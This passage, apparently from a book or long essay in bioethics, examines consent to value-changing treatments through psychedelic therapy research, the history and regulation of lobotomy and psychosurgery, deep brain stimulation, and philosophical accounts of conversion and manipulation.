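Warning a patient that she may become more spiritual could also make that change more likely. Psychedelics make people more suggestible, and Jacobs notes that the preparation for a session, including the discussion of consent, influences the session itself. In *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research*, Cheung and Yaden (2024) raise a similar concern about the philosopher Peter Sjöstedt-Hughes's proposal to offer patients an optional discussion of theories of reality after the drug session. They think presenting several theories might pressure patients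 to pick one and might enlarge changes in belief that are usually small. They would prefer clinicians to wait for patients to raise the subject.

Waiting to discuss religious change makes sense after the session but would be a mistake beforehand, because a patient who would hate to become religious can weigh that risk only if somebody tells her about it. A clinic could reduce the danger of suggestion by giving her figures and mentioning that many people don't change.

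### The same problem in ordinary medicine

If patients could consent only to treatments they could imagine, they could consent to very few. Jacobs accepts that taking any mind-altering medicine for the first time is a new kind of experience, as is the pain of donating bone marrow. Smith and Sisti add that people validly consent to marriage, new jobs and ordinary psychotherapy without being able to fully imagine the results.

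Villiger replies that most of these change a person gradually, so she can stop partway through, and that people can leave a new job they dislike. A single dose of psilocybin, by contrast, can have its effect in one day. Becoming a parent is just as abrupt and even harder to undo, but Villiger thinks doctors may owe their patients a higher standard of consent than partners owe each other.

Jacobs thinks the new difficulty with psychedelics is mainly that they may change values, but other treatments do this too. Fertility treatment turns people into parents. The parents of a gravely ill child may have to choose between an operation that leaves the child disabled and letting the child die, and either would change them. Jacobs answers that fertility patients want the transformation, whereas people with depression usually just want their symptoms to stop. He admits this distinction isn't always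 clear, because psychedelic therapy may relieve a dying patient's distress by changing her outlook. He also accepts that psychoanalysis raises the same problem, since a patient can't tell at the start what she will discover or come to want.

The comparison with ordinary medicine is a good reply to the claim that patients must know what a treatment feels like. If that claim were true, nobody could give informed consent to a first general anaesthetic. The comparison is a weaker reply to the worry about changes in values, because Jacobs can say that psychoanalysis and some other treatments raise the same worry. How serious the worry is depends on how often these drugs change people's values, and by how much. Jacobs cites an early pooled analysis of psilocybin experiments in which 18 per cent of participants reported changes in their values that they considered good, and 5 per cent reported changes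 they considered bad. A doctor could give patients these figures, but participants judged the changes after they had happened, so the 18 per cent could include people who would have been appalled by the changes beforehand.

### Atheists who stopped being atheists

The most dramatic figures come from retrospective surveys. In *Survey of entity encounter experiences occasioned by inhaled N,N-dimethyltryptamine*, Davis, Clifton and colleagues (2020) asked 2,561 people online about their most memorable encounter with a seemingly independent being after inhaling the psychedelic DMT. More than half of those who said they had been atheists before the encounter no longer were afterwards.

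This doesn't mean that DMT converts half of the atheists who try it, because the researchers had asked only for people who had met a being. Most of the respondents thought that the being was real and went on existing after the drug wore off. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Experiences of 'Ultimate Reality' or 'God' Confer Lasting Benefits to Mental Health* reports another survey, in which all the respondents had experienced what they considered an encounter with God. More than two-thirds of the atheists among them gave up atheism, whether or not they had taken a drug. This is unsurprising among people who describe their experience as meeting God.

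Nayak, White and colleagues (2024), in *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, recruited adults who were already planning to take psilocybin, using advertisements that didn't mention beliefs. Participants described themselves as nonbelievers, agnostics or believers when they enrolled and again two to three months after taking the drug. Of the 657 people who answered both times, 24.4 per cent were nonbelievers beforehand and 25.4 per cent afterwards. Among the 172 who had never taken a psychedelic before, the figure rose from 26 to 28 per cent.

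Nayak had asked the same question in an earlier survey, but he had advertised for people whose beliefs had changed and asked them to recall what they used to think. The share of nonbelievers in that survey fell from 36 to 13 per cent. The different advertisements probably explain much of the contrast with the new study, and faulty memory may explain some of it. People in both studies also rated how conscious various animals and objects were. Their ratings after the drug were similar, but the earlier ratings that people recalled in the first survey were lower than those that people in the new study gave before taking the drug. People may exaggerate how much a psychedelic changed them because they misremember what they were like before. If so, a former patient may give an unreliable account of her earlier self even when she is trying to be fair.

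The new study has weaknesses too. Only about 8 per cent of the nearly 8,000 people who enrolled are in the final comparison. Most had used psychedelics before, and there was no control group. The totals could also stay the same if some people started believing in God while a similar number stopped. A patient who wants to know whether she will change would need to know how many people changed in each direction.

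Beliefs about which living things are conscious did change. In *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness*, Nayak and Griffiths (2022) surveyed 1,606 people, who recalled becoming much more likely to think that animals and even plants are conscious. The share who thought insects are conscious rose from 33 to 57 per cent. When Nayak and colleagues later questioned people before and after they took psilocybin, average agreement that some insects are conscious rose from 0.85 to 1.38 on a scale from −3 to +3. The effect was smaller than the survey had suggested, but it could still change what someone is willing to eat.

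### Beliefs about what reality is made of

Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, also questioned people before and after, and found a larger change. Participants, who took a psychedelic at a ceremony or retreat, rated statements about whether the mind is only a product of the brain, whether other realms exist, and whether everything has some kind of consciousness. Among the 122 people in the main comparison, beliefs shifted away from physicalism, the view that reality is entirely physical, by 0.33 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.46 after six months. For people taking a psychedelic for the first time, the shift was 0.73 after six months.

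The researchers then checked this in a trial with 59 depressed patients. Thirty received two full doses of psilocybin, and 29 received the standard antidepressant escitalopram plus two doses of psilocybin too small to have much effect. The full-dose group moved away from physicalism by 0.45 standard deviations, and the other group moved by a statistically insignificant 0.2. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant, on a test that looked only for a change in the expected direction. Patients could usually tell which treatment they had received, and they may have known what psychedelics are supposed to do to people.

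The company people keep while taking the drug may explain why Timmermann and colleagues found a shift in beliefs about mind and matter while Nayak and colleagues found almost none. Only 2 to 4 per cent of Nayak's participants took psilocybin in a ceremony. At the ceremonies Timmermann's team studied, beliefs changed more in people who felt emotionally in tune with the rest of the group, especially if they also tended to go along with their peers. First-time users may be more easily affected too, since the few in Nayak's study did become somewhat less materialist. A clinic's staff and decor may therefore influence its patients' beliefs as much as the dose does.

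People who moved away from physicalism also tended to report better wellbeing. Jylkkä, Krabbe and Jern (2024), in *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics*, found a similar pattern among 701 people who had used psychedelics. Those who leaned towards idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental, tended to feel better. But the researchers questioned everyone only once, so they can't tell whether the drugs changed people's beliefs or people with such beliefs are more attracted to the drugs. Either way, a patient who cares about believing what is true may regard a comforting change of belief as a harm, and could reasonably want a warning about it even if everyone who had changed was happier.

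### Values and politics

Until recently, most of the evidence that psychedelics change values, as distinct from beliefs about reality, came from surveys and from trials without a placebo. *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) analyses a placebo-controlled trial with 89 healthy volunteers at King's College London. Thirty took 25 mg of psilocybin, 30 took 10 mg and 29 took a placebo. Eight days later, and again on day 85, they rated how much 50 attitudes and values had changed since the session, from −2 for a strong decrease to +2 for a strong increase. The table gives some of the average ratings on day 85, minus the placebo group's average.

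| Rated change, compared with placebo | 10 mg | 25 mg |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 items | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Self-acceptance | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Concern for others | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Spirituality | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Religiousness | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Concern with worldly achievement | −0.25 | −0.10 |

The figures for religiousness, and for worldly achievement at the higher dose, are small enough to be due to chance. The rest suggest a modest change that most people would welcome. An average of 0.37 is a little over a third of the way from "no change" to the mildest increase on the scale. The average would be the same if 37 people in every hundred reported that mildest increase on every item and the other 63 reported no change. A patient deciding whether to take part would want to know whether the change was spread across most people or limited to some of them.

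The main weakness is that nobody measured the volunteers' values before the session. As in the surveys about atheism, people had to judge how much they had changed, and those on psilocybin almost certainly knew that they had taken it. If they expected it to make them kinder, they may have concluded that it had. The researchers did measure personality before and after, using a standard questionnaire, and found no difference between psilocybin and placebo. They found none in psychiatric symptoms either, although healthy volunteers have few to begin with. The larger dose also didn't produce a larger change in values, which is a little suspicious. Compass Pathways, which makes the psilocybin, paid for the trial.

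If the composer enrolled in a trial like this, she might care slightly less about worldly success afterward. Nothing in the results suggests that she would abandon the opera.

Political attitudes have attracted attention since the 1960s, when many people thought that LSD would turn its users against authority. Lyons and Carhart-Harris (2018), in *Increased nature relatedness and decreased authoritarian political views after psilocybin*, seemed to find some support for this idea, but they gave psilocybin to only seven patients and compared them with seven people who received no treatment. Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited*, tested the idea again in three larger groups. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with five statements, such as that schools should teach children to obey authority.

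The largest group was people planning to take a psychedelic on their own. Of the 629 who answered beforehand, 269 answered again after two weeks and 180 after four. Their average score fell from 1.87 to 1.79. The second group was 28 healthy volunteers who had never taken a psychedelic. They received 1 mg of psilocybin, too little to feel, and then 25 mg a month later, without being told which dose was which. Their average score was 2.09 before the full dose and 1.96 four weeks after it. The third group was the 59 depressed patients from the escitalopram trial. The average score fell from 2.24 to 2.21 for those on psilocybin and from 2.18 to 2.12 for those on escitalopram.

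None of these changes was statistically significant. But the participants started with very low scores, so they had little room to become less authoritarian, and the second group was so small that the results are consistent with a real drop of about a third of a point. Conservative participants would provide a better test. Still, people's metaphysical beliefs can apparently change without their political attitudes changing too. The patients in the third group moved away from physicalism, according to Timmermann and colleagues, while their views about law and obedience hardly changed.

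### Losing a worldview

A small average change can hide large changes in a few people. In *Navigating groundlessness*, Argyri, Evans and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people who had struggled to make sense of reality or their own existence after a psychedelic experience. One, an atheist dominatrix, became a Buddhist nun. Another, an atheist clerk in the US Air Force, became a medium. A third, Cal, had been thinking of becoming a rabbi but became a pagan priestess. Cal had smoked cannabis without knowing that it contained DMT, and so had not chosen to take a psychedelic.

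Eight people described moving from atheism and materialism to a spiritual outlook, the most common change. Two instead adopted a more scientific view to get out of their crisis. Fifteen had periods when they or the world seemed unreal, and 11 found it very hard to work or study. Most said that physical activities such as yoga, swimming or walking barefoot on grass helped them get better. Many also found it useful to treat what they had seen as a fact about their own minds rather than about the universe.

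These interviews can't show how common such distress is, because the researchers chose the 26 people for having it, from a survey of 608 people who had all had difficulties lasting more than a day. A few of the 26 had taken only cannabis or MDMA, which many researchers don't count as classic psychedelics.

Eight of the 26 grieved for the person they used to be. One of them, Elijah, said he would love to get back to how he was before he had "all this knowledge". His regret shows that a psychedelic can overturn someone's worldview without making him approve of the result. This makes other users' gladness somewhat better evidence than that of the clinic's patients. But Elijah can't go back, because he can't forget what he now thinks he knows.

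### What the rules require

Compass has completed its application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval of its psilocybin for treatment-resistant depression. The FDA has also issued final guidance on how to run trials of psychedelic drugs, but its guidance is advisory and can't by itself oblige anyone to warn volunteers about changes in outlook. The FDA's binding regulations on consent to research do require investigators to describe "reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts", but they don't mention beliefs or values. An investigator who sees becoming more spiritual as a benefit, or a mere curiosity, might not consider it a risk.

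If the FDA approves the drug, consent to ordinary treatment will depend mostly on state law. In some states, doctors must disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose, and in others, what a reasonable patient would want to know. Smith and Sisti rely on the second standard to argue for enhanced consent. Timmermann and colleagues also think clinics may have an ethical duty to mention changes in belief. Nayak and colleagues suspect people have exaggerated the danger, but they don't want anyone to use their results to justify relaxing the safeguards.

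Under the patient's standard, a warning can be justified even if the average change is small. Surgeons routinely mention complications that affect one patient in a hundred. A devout Catholic or a committed atheist might well care more about a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing that commitment than about a much larger chance of a headache.

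## Damage to the capacity to judge: lobotomy and its regulation

Elijah, who wanted to return to how he was before a psychedelic overturned his worldview, could at least compare his old outlook with his new one and say which he preferred. Brain damage can leave a person unable to make that comparison. In the mid-twentieth century, surgeons caused such damage in thousands of people, usually hoping to help them, and the patients they harmed most were often the least able to complain.

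### Four abilities

Decision-making capacity is what a patient needs in order to decide about treatment for herself. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* sets out an influential model by Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum, in which it consists of four abilities:

- understanding the information that bears on the decision
- appreciating what the information means for her own situation
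- reasoning with it to compare the options
- expressing a choice

Each ability comes in degrees, but a doctor or judge who assesses capacity has to answer yes or no. A patient who reasons somewhat worse than she used to may still count as fully able to decide.

The composer would probably pass this test after the clinic's treatment. She could describe what the clinic had done, recognize that it had happened to her, weigh contentment against opera, and say that she was happy as she was. The test ignores her preferences for a good reason, since otherwise a doctor could overrule any patient whose values he disliked, but as a result it can't detect value editing.

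Suppose the treatment had gone wrong, and she could no longer hold two possible lives in mind long enough to compare them. Her old values might survive, but she couldn't use them, or any new ones, to judge anything. If only her values had changed, she could still notice that the treatment had failed by her new standards, perhaps because it had made her lonely, and her friends could still argue with her about it. Without the ability to judge, she might be lonely and never connect it with the treatment.

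Apathy is harder to classify. *Assessment of decisional capacity* (2025) reviews the tests doctors use and reports that most check whether a patient grasps the facts, and some check whether she can compare options logically and consistently. An apathetic patient could pass these tests without caring which option she got. *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* reviews the arguments about whether a test should also cover emotions and values. Adding them might identify the apathetic patient, but it might also disqualify someone whose values are just unusual.

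### Forty thousand operations

In 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz heard that removing part of the frontal lobes had calmed some monkeys and chimpanzees. He and the surgeon Almeida Lima began operating on psychiatric patients the same year, according to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977). They first destroyed tissue by injecting alcohol into the frontal lobes and later cut it with a hand-held instrument.

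Moniz reported that 14 of his first 20 patients improved. Porfyri and Tarantili (2025), in *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery*, count seven complete remissions and seven mild improvements. *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery* suggests that Moniz may have reported selectively or measured inaccurately. In a 1937 paper, he called the operation "always safe" and mentioned no adverse events. He won a Nobel Prize in 1949.

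The neurologist Walter Freeman and the neurosurgeon James Watts brought the operation to the United States in 1936 and developed their own version, the prefrontal lobotomy. Six days after surgery, their first patient, Alice Hammatt, was disoriented and agitated and had trouble with language. Porfyri and Tarantili note that the operation was still considered a success. By his retirement, Freeman had performed or supervised more than 3,500 operations. American surgeons performed an estimated 40,000 lobotomies, most of them in the ten years after 1945. In England and Wales, over 10,000 patients had the operation between 1942 and 1954, according to *Family influence and psychiatric care*, a history of mental hospitals in Devon.

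Lobotomy patients were often desperately ill, and doctors had little else to offer them. *The Results in 178 Cases of Prefrontal Leucotomy* (Hare, 1952) reports that hospitals in Bristol chose patients for whom other treatments had failed and who had almost no chance of recovering unaided. The doctors also preferred patients who still showed emotional tension or an interest in other people, although the operation tended to weaken such feelings.

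*Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network* (2026) lists the main kinds of damage. Some patients lost initiative, and some became indifferent. Others lost control of their social behaviour, or the ability to plan and organize their actions. This damage can affect several of the four abilities. A patient who can't plan will struggle to compare two courses of action, an indifferent one may not appreciate that a risk applies to her, and one without initiative may never express a choice unless asked.

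### What counted as success

Doctors often judged a lobotomy by whether the patient was calmer, whether she could leave hospital, and whether her family was satisfied. These can be real benefits. Someone who had spent years in terror on a locked ward was better off at home and unafraid, even if she had become rather dull. In England and Wales, more than 40 per cent of patients had recovered or greatly improved by the standards of the time. But a doctor quoted in the Devon history thought every patient probably lost "some spontaneity, some sparkle, some flavour of the personality".

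Other people also benefited when patients became quiet. The Devon hospitals hoped the operation would help staff as well as patients, and patients who had become "degraded in habits" were among those said to respond well. *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* describes lobotomy as partly a way to relieve overcrowded asylums. Relatives were better placed than most to notice what a patient had lost, because they remembered her from before she was ill. But they had also lived with her illness, and could easily mistake a daughter's quiet obedience for a cure.

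The patients' own lack of complaint was worse evidence still. To complain, a patient has to notice a loss, mind it, and do something about it, and a lobotomy could interfere with all of these. Suppose a surgeon harms 40 patients in every hundred, and a harmed patient normally has an 80 per cent chance of complaining. He will hear 32 complaints. If the harm also leaves three quarters of those 40 patients unable to protest, he will hear only eight:

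Complaints = 40 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 8

If a clumsier surgeon harmed 60 of every 100 patients and left only one in ten of those able to complain, at most six would complain. Anyone who compared the two surgeons by their number of complaints would send patients to the one who harmed more of them.

The composer's clinic could get misleading answers from its patients by changing what they want. A lobotomy could keep patients from complaining by damaging their capacity to judge the result, even if their wants stayed the same. In principle, this damage is easier to detect than a change in wants, because an examiner can test memory or planning without knowing what the patient values.

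Some patients said the operation had helped them, and some went back to work. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, which discusses the psychologist Elliot Valenstein's history of lobotomy, mentions these patients but adds that most did not recover like this and many could no longer look after themselves. The testimony of those who recovered deserves some weight, since a person who can hold down a job could probably also say if the operation had harmed her. But it is little evidence of how the operation affected the patients who stayed in hospital and gave no testimony.

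New psychiatric drugs and reports of lobotomy's side effects led to a sharp fall in its use by the late 1950s. In the 1960s, surgeons began to destroy much smaller areas of the brain, and the public began to worry that governments would use these operations to control criminals and dissidents.

### A consent that didn't outlast the hospital

In 1972 two doctors at a state clinic in Michigan, Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb, planned to treat violent men by destroying part of the amygdala, a brain structure involved in anger and fear. They wanted to compare the surgery with a drug that suppresses male hormones. They hoped for 24 subjects but found only one suitable for surgery, a man identified in court as John Doe. He had been in a state hospital since 1955, when a court committed him without trial after prosecutors charged him with murdering and raping a student nurse.

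In *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), the Wayne County Circuit Court ruled that a patient detained against his will could not give valid consent to experimental psychosurgery. The patient, Doe, had signed a consent form, and two review committees had approved the operation. Days before surgeons were due to put electrodes in his brain, the lawyer Gabe Kaimowitz went to the newspapers and then to court. The state stopped funding the project, but the judges decided the case anyway because the experiment could resume.

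The judges based this on the usual requirements that consent be competent, informed and voluntary. Doe had spent 17 years in a place where staff made nearly every decision for him, and he testified that it was extraordinary for a doctor to ask what he wanted. The judges thought such a life weakens a person's ability to make a decision this serious, however intelligent he is. They also thought nobody could give informed consent when even experts knew so little about the effects. And they doubted that Doe was free to refuse, because the staff controlled whether he could have a lamp in his room or go on a picnic with his family, and his release might depend on pleasing them.

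The point about ignorance, by itself, would also invalidate a free patient's consent, because a free patient would have known no more than Doe did. The point about freedom is better, and what Doe did next supports it. In January 1973, while still confined, he said he would want the surgery even if he weren't in an institution, provided tests showed it would help. After the court held his detention unconstitutional and ordered his release, he withdrew his consent. He may have been telling the truth in January and learned something from the trial, but his prediction of what he would want if he were free was wrong.

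The judges also relied on the First Amendment, which protects people's freedom to express ideas. They argued that this freedom means nothing unless it also protects the ability to have ideas. They wanted to protect Doe's ability to think, whatever his ideas were. But a detained patient could still consent to accepted brain operations, and might one day be able to consent to this one if it stopped being experimental.

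### The commission that declined to ban it

Congress had meanwhile asked a national commission to study psychosurgery. The commission's 1977 report was more favourable than many had expected. In *The Attempted Revival of Psychosurgery*, the lawyer George Annas wrote that it was surprising for a body set up to protect research subjects to promote a controversial experiment.

The commission had paid two teams to examine 61 patients of four surgeons. Most of these patients had undergone much smaller operations than the old lobotomies. Allan Mirsky and Maressa Orzack's team saw 27 and compared them with eight similar patients who had not had surgery. Fourteen of the 27 had done very well, were enthusiastic about the operation, and would have it again in similar circumstances. Hans-Lukas Teuber's team saw the other 34. Nine of 11 patients with chronic pain got complete or nearly complete relief,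 and five of seven with depression got at least some. Results for the remaining 16 were mixed.

Both teams tested the patients' abilities and asked for their opinions. They found little damage that they could attribute to the surgery, though Mirsky's patients had more trouble than the comparison group adapting when the rule for sorting a pack of cards changed. On a test of attention, the patients who had done well responded to the wrong signals less often than people who had never had the operation. The groups were small, but these results are some evidence that the patients' satisfaction didn't come from losing the ability to notice harm.

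Their approval still had other possible causes. Teuber's 16 patients with mixed results supported their surgeon anyway. The commission remarked on how devoted the patients and surgeons were to each other, and thought this might explain part of the benefit.

Annas disputed the success rate. He calculated that leaving out the pain patients lowered it from a majority to about 43 per cent. Twenty of the remaining 46 patients had had more than one operation, and counting the earlier operations as failures lowered the rate to below 30 per cent, which was less than an estimate of how often surgery works purely as a placebo. Counting them as failures is harsh, since a patient who recovers after a second operation has still recovered. His complaint about selection is harder to answer, because the four surgeons had volunteered their patients for study, and a surgeon with many bad results had good reason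 not to.

The commission recommended strict review instead of a ban. It agreed with the Michigan judges that life in an institution can make people less able to choose freely, but thought it unfair to assume that no detained patient could consent. Annas called it cavalier to dismiss the ruling this way, because the commission had studied no detained patients and no operations on the amygdala for violence. Patricia King, a lawyer on the commission, dissented because she wanted a court to review operations on voluntary hospital patients too. Some of them might have "agreed" to enter hospital in exchange for lighter criminal charges, and the commission had no data on how often that happened.

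### Consent and somebody else's approval

Several governments arrived at a similar solution, in which the patient's consent is necessary but not sufficient:

| Rule | Who must approve besides the patient | If the patient can't consent |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 1973 | A nine-member state board | A guardian may consent |
| California, 1976 | Three independent doctors | No operation |
| US commission's proposal, 1977 | A hospital review board, plus a national board and sometimes a court for patients in institutions | A guardian may consent if the patient doesn't object and a court approves |
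| England and Wales, 1983 | An independent doctor and two other people | No operation |

Oregon's board had to find that the patient's consent was voluntary and informed and that the operation was appropriate for that patient. An operation was appropriate only if, among other things, all the usual treatments had failed. The English Mental Health Act requires an independent doctor and two people who are not doctors to all certify that the patient understands the treatment and has consented. Only the doctor must also certify that the treatment is appropriate. These requirements apply even to patients who are in hospital by choice.

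With most treatments, a patient who has made a mistake can complain, stop, or sue, and doctors learn from that. An operation that damages her judgment may remove those checks, so other people need to review the decision beforehand, even though requiring strangers to approve a capable adult's choice may seem paternalistic. The commission would also have forbidden surgeons to operate on any adult who objected, even one whom a court had declared incompetent. It is sensible to give refusal more weight than consent, because a patient who refuses can still change his mind.

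Review can also harm patients. In *Aden v. Younger* (1976), the California Court of Appeal explained that state law let patients refuse psychosurgery and withdraw their written consent at any time. The court accepted that the law must protect freedom of thought, but noted that severe mental illness also restricts it, so a committee that blocks a treatment may leave a patient's thought restricted by her illness. The court therefore allowed committees to judge the merits of psychosurgery, which was experimental and highly intrusive, but not of electroshock for competent, willing patients.

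Oregon's rules and the commission's both required a medical need for brain surgery, so the composer, who has no illness to treat, could not have had it under either.

In 2026 the rules still vary by jurisdiction. Oregon abolished its board in the 1980s and can now discipline doctors for performing psychosurgery. England amended its mental health law extensively in 2025 but kept the rule requiring both consent and approval. That rule covers operations that destroy brain tissue, but not deep brain stimulation, which surgeons adopted later. Pugh, Aziz and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Deep brain stimulation and revising the Mental Health Act* that doctors in England and Wales could lawfully give some psychiatric patients this treatment without their consent, and argued for safeguards specific to it. Scotland already applies its rules on psychiatric brain surgery to stimulation. In the United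 States, the FDA has allowed stimulation for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder since 2009 under an exemption that requires local review.

### A treatment with an off switch

Deep brain stimulation is a common treatment for Parkinson's disease, and surgeons also offer it experimentally for some psychiatric disorders. Unlike a lobotomy, it can be switched off. In *No going back?*, the philosopher Jonathan Pugh (2019) distinguishes effects that are merely temporary from those that people can control. A cold is temporary, but nobody can decide when it will end. People can control many effects of stimulation, which stop when the current is turned off and return when it is turned back on.

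Not every effect of stimulation is reversible. Inserting the electrodes damages a little brain tissue, and some patients who had received stimulation for more than four and a half years kept its benefits after it stopped, perhaps because their brains had reorganized. Pugh also concedes that reversibility isn't always an advantage, since a successful operation that destroys tissue gives permanent relief and leaves no device to maintain. His main argument for stimulation is that patients can try living with it before they decide whether to continue. This partly answers Paul's worry about choosing a life one can't imagine.

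His example is a 62-year-old Dutch man with Parkinson's disease, whose case Albert Leentjens and colleagues published in 2004. Stimulation let him move acceptably well but made him manic. His doctors could not control the mania with drugs, and they judged him incapable of making decisions while it lasted. If the stimulator stayed on, he would have to live in a psychiatric ward. When they switched it off, he recovered his judgment but was so disabled that he would have to live in a nursing home.

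The doctors asked the man himself, with the stimulator off, and he chose to have it on.

They were right to ask him in that state, because if they had asked only while he was manic, his answer would have been no better evidence than the gladness of the clinic's patients. Unlike the composer, he had also experienced both lives. But he was severely disabled when he chose, which could make almost any alternative look attractive, and he may have remembered the elation of mania better than its costs.

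Nobody knows his reasons. He may simply have wanted to walk. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he may have felt more like himself under stimulation, but *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (2026) calls this speculative because it rests on Kraemer's interpretation, not on anything the man said.

By choosing stimulation, he gave up the ability to decide competently whether to stop it. In that respect his choice resembled an advance directive, in which a person decides now for a time when she will be unable to. His doctors could still switch the device off and ask him again, whereas no lobotomist could reverse the operation. But he depended on them to think of it, since a manic patient might see no reason to reconsider.

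### How often stimulation changes people

Cases like this one have led many philosophers to warn that stimulation can change a patient's personality or sense of self. In 2018 Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argued that these warnings went beyond the evidence. According to *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, Gilbert's team found that 21 of 64 papers identified personality changes after stimulation, but thought that only eight of those 21 offered significant evidence.

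This is a fair criticism of the warnings, but the figures are counts of papers, so they don't show how many patients changed. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, name the lack of randomized trials as a general weakness of the research. Four years later, the evidence on the ethics of stimulation was still limited. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) covers 77 papers, of which 65 were reviews or opinion pieces, ten were interview studies, and two contained original quantitative data.

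In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) replied to Gilbert that the trials he wanted may be unable to show whether stimulation directly causes a change. A patient might become irritable because of the current, because her Parkinson's disease is getting worse, or because she has been ill for so long that she finds it hard to live as a healthy person. Doctors can test the first explanation by switching the current off without telling her. But if she is still irritable an hour later, the current could still be the cause, because its effects might take months to fade.

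People in this debate also disagree about which changes matter. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, notes that some patients with Parkinson's disease have become hypersexual or apathetic as side effects. In psychiatry, by contrast, doctors may intend to change a patient's emotions and behaviour, so a change can mean that the treatment has worked. Apathy is easier to miss than hypersexuality, because an apathetic patient may tell his doctor that everything is fine, whereas a patient's wife will probably notice if he becomes hypersexual.

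## Reasons, pressure and manipulation: conversion, radicalization and deprogramming

In the 1970s, parents in the United States and Britain watched their grown children abandon promising careers to sell flowers for the Unification Church, which the Korean evangelist Sun Myung Moon had founded in 1954. The converts said they had joined freely and were glad of it. Many parents thought the Church had brainwashed their children. Some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap the converts and hold them until they gave up their new beliefs, and some of the people deprogrammed this way were also glad it had happened.

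People may approve of a change in their values whether or not it was legitimate, so philosophers have looked for other tests of legitimacy. They have considered how a person's desires fit together now, how she came to have them, and whether she responds to reasons.

### Saul and Beth

A convert and a victim of manipulation illustrate how the tests work. According to the Book of Acts, Saul of Tarsus was on his way to Damascus to arrest followers of Jesus when a light from heaven flashed around him and he heard Jesus ask, "Why do you persecute me?" Saul became a Christian preacher, better known as the apostle Paul.

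The philosopher Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes Ann and Beth, two philosophers in the same department. Ann works harder than anyone else there because she has decided, after long thought, that nothing matters more to her than philosophy. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things as well. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly copy Ann's values into her. Beth wakes up wanting to work all hours, thinks it over, and wholeheartedly approves of her new values.

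On Frankfurt's account, all that matters is whether a person endorses her own desires, and Saul and Beth both do. Frankfurt accepted that people who identify wholeheartedly with their desires are responsible for acting on them, even if a manipulator supplied those desires. Beth may deserve the credit for her next book, but the dean has still wronged her.

Mele concludes that it matters how a person came to hold their values. Ann arrived at hers by thinking, whereas the brainwashers bypassed Beth's thinking altogether. This view is right about Beth, but it also counts against Saul. In *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion*, Faulkner (2019) compares the cause of a revelation like Saul's to a blow to the head, because it produces the new outlook without giving a reason for it.

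The philosopher John Christman proposes instead that, roughly, a person's values are her own if she could think clearly about how she got them and not feel alienated from them. Saul passes this test easily, since he knew what had happened on the road and told people about it. But the test relies on the later self's opinion, which the change may have produced. Beth might be furious if she found out about the dean. If the brainwashers had also removed her objection to brainwashing, though, she would regard what they did as a favour. Christman discounts the answers of people who cannot reflect properly, but that does not rule out Beth's answer, because she can reflect as well as Ann can.

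John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza emphasize responsiveness to reasons in their theory of responsibility. Beth meets that requirement, since she would take a holiday if a doctor warned her about her heart, just as Ann would. A more revealing test is whether reasons caused the change, and nobody gave Beth any. The test is harder to apply to Saul because we must first decide whether his vision was genuine. If Jesus really spoke to him, he had excellent evidence, and if he had a seizure, he had none, but he might have been equally certain either way.

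A judge or a worried parent can avoid that problem by asking about the conditions of the change. Did the persuaders tell the truth about who they were? Could the person leave, spend time alone, and talk to people who disagreed? Someone may still end up believing nonsense under good conditions, but she will have had a chance to notice, which Beth did not. Saul's vision came without warning, but afterwards he could question it and talk to anyone he liked.

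### Working towards a value

Few people's values change as suddenly as Saul's did on the road to Damascus. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses people who work towards a value they only partly grasp. A student in a music class may suspect that there is more to a symphony than she can hear. She doesn't yet love the music, so she motivates herself to listen with the thought of a good grade or a piece of chocolate. She knows these aren't the real reasons to listen, and she expects to understand those better later. Callard calls a reason of this kind "proleptic", meaning that it anticipates a value the person has yet to learn. An ambitious person, by contrast, already understands the money or status she is after.

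The composer could aspire to a quieter life by taking Sundays off and seeing whether her restlessness gave way to something she valued. If it didn't, she could go back to the opera. But the clinic's treatment would make her value the quiet life whether or not she had found anything good about it.

Aspiration can also go badly wrong. A young man drawn to a violent movement may feel that he half understands a noble cause and study hard to understand the rest. If his mentor treats every doubt as proof that he has more to learn, he can never discover that there was nothing to learn. An honest teacher has to accept that a student may study something carefully and still not come to value it.

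Faulkner considers changes that are harder to work towards. In what he takes to be the standard case of conversion, the person could not have seen or reasoned her way to the new outlook from the old one. She also doesn't choose the change, which fits Ullmann-Margalit's observation that converts feel they have no choice. Afterwards, she can't show that the new outlook is better, because the two outlooks share no standard for judging this. Converts do explain their past mistakes, as Paul does when he describes his earlier self as blinded by sin, but in doing so they already assume that the new outlook is correct.

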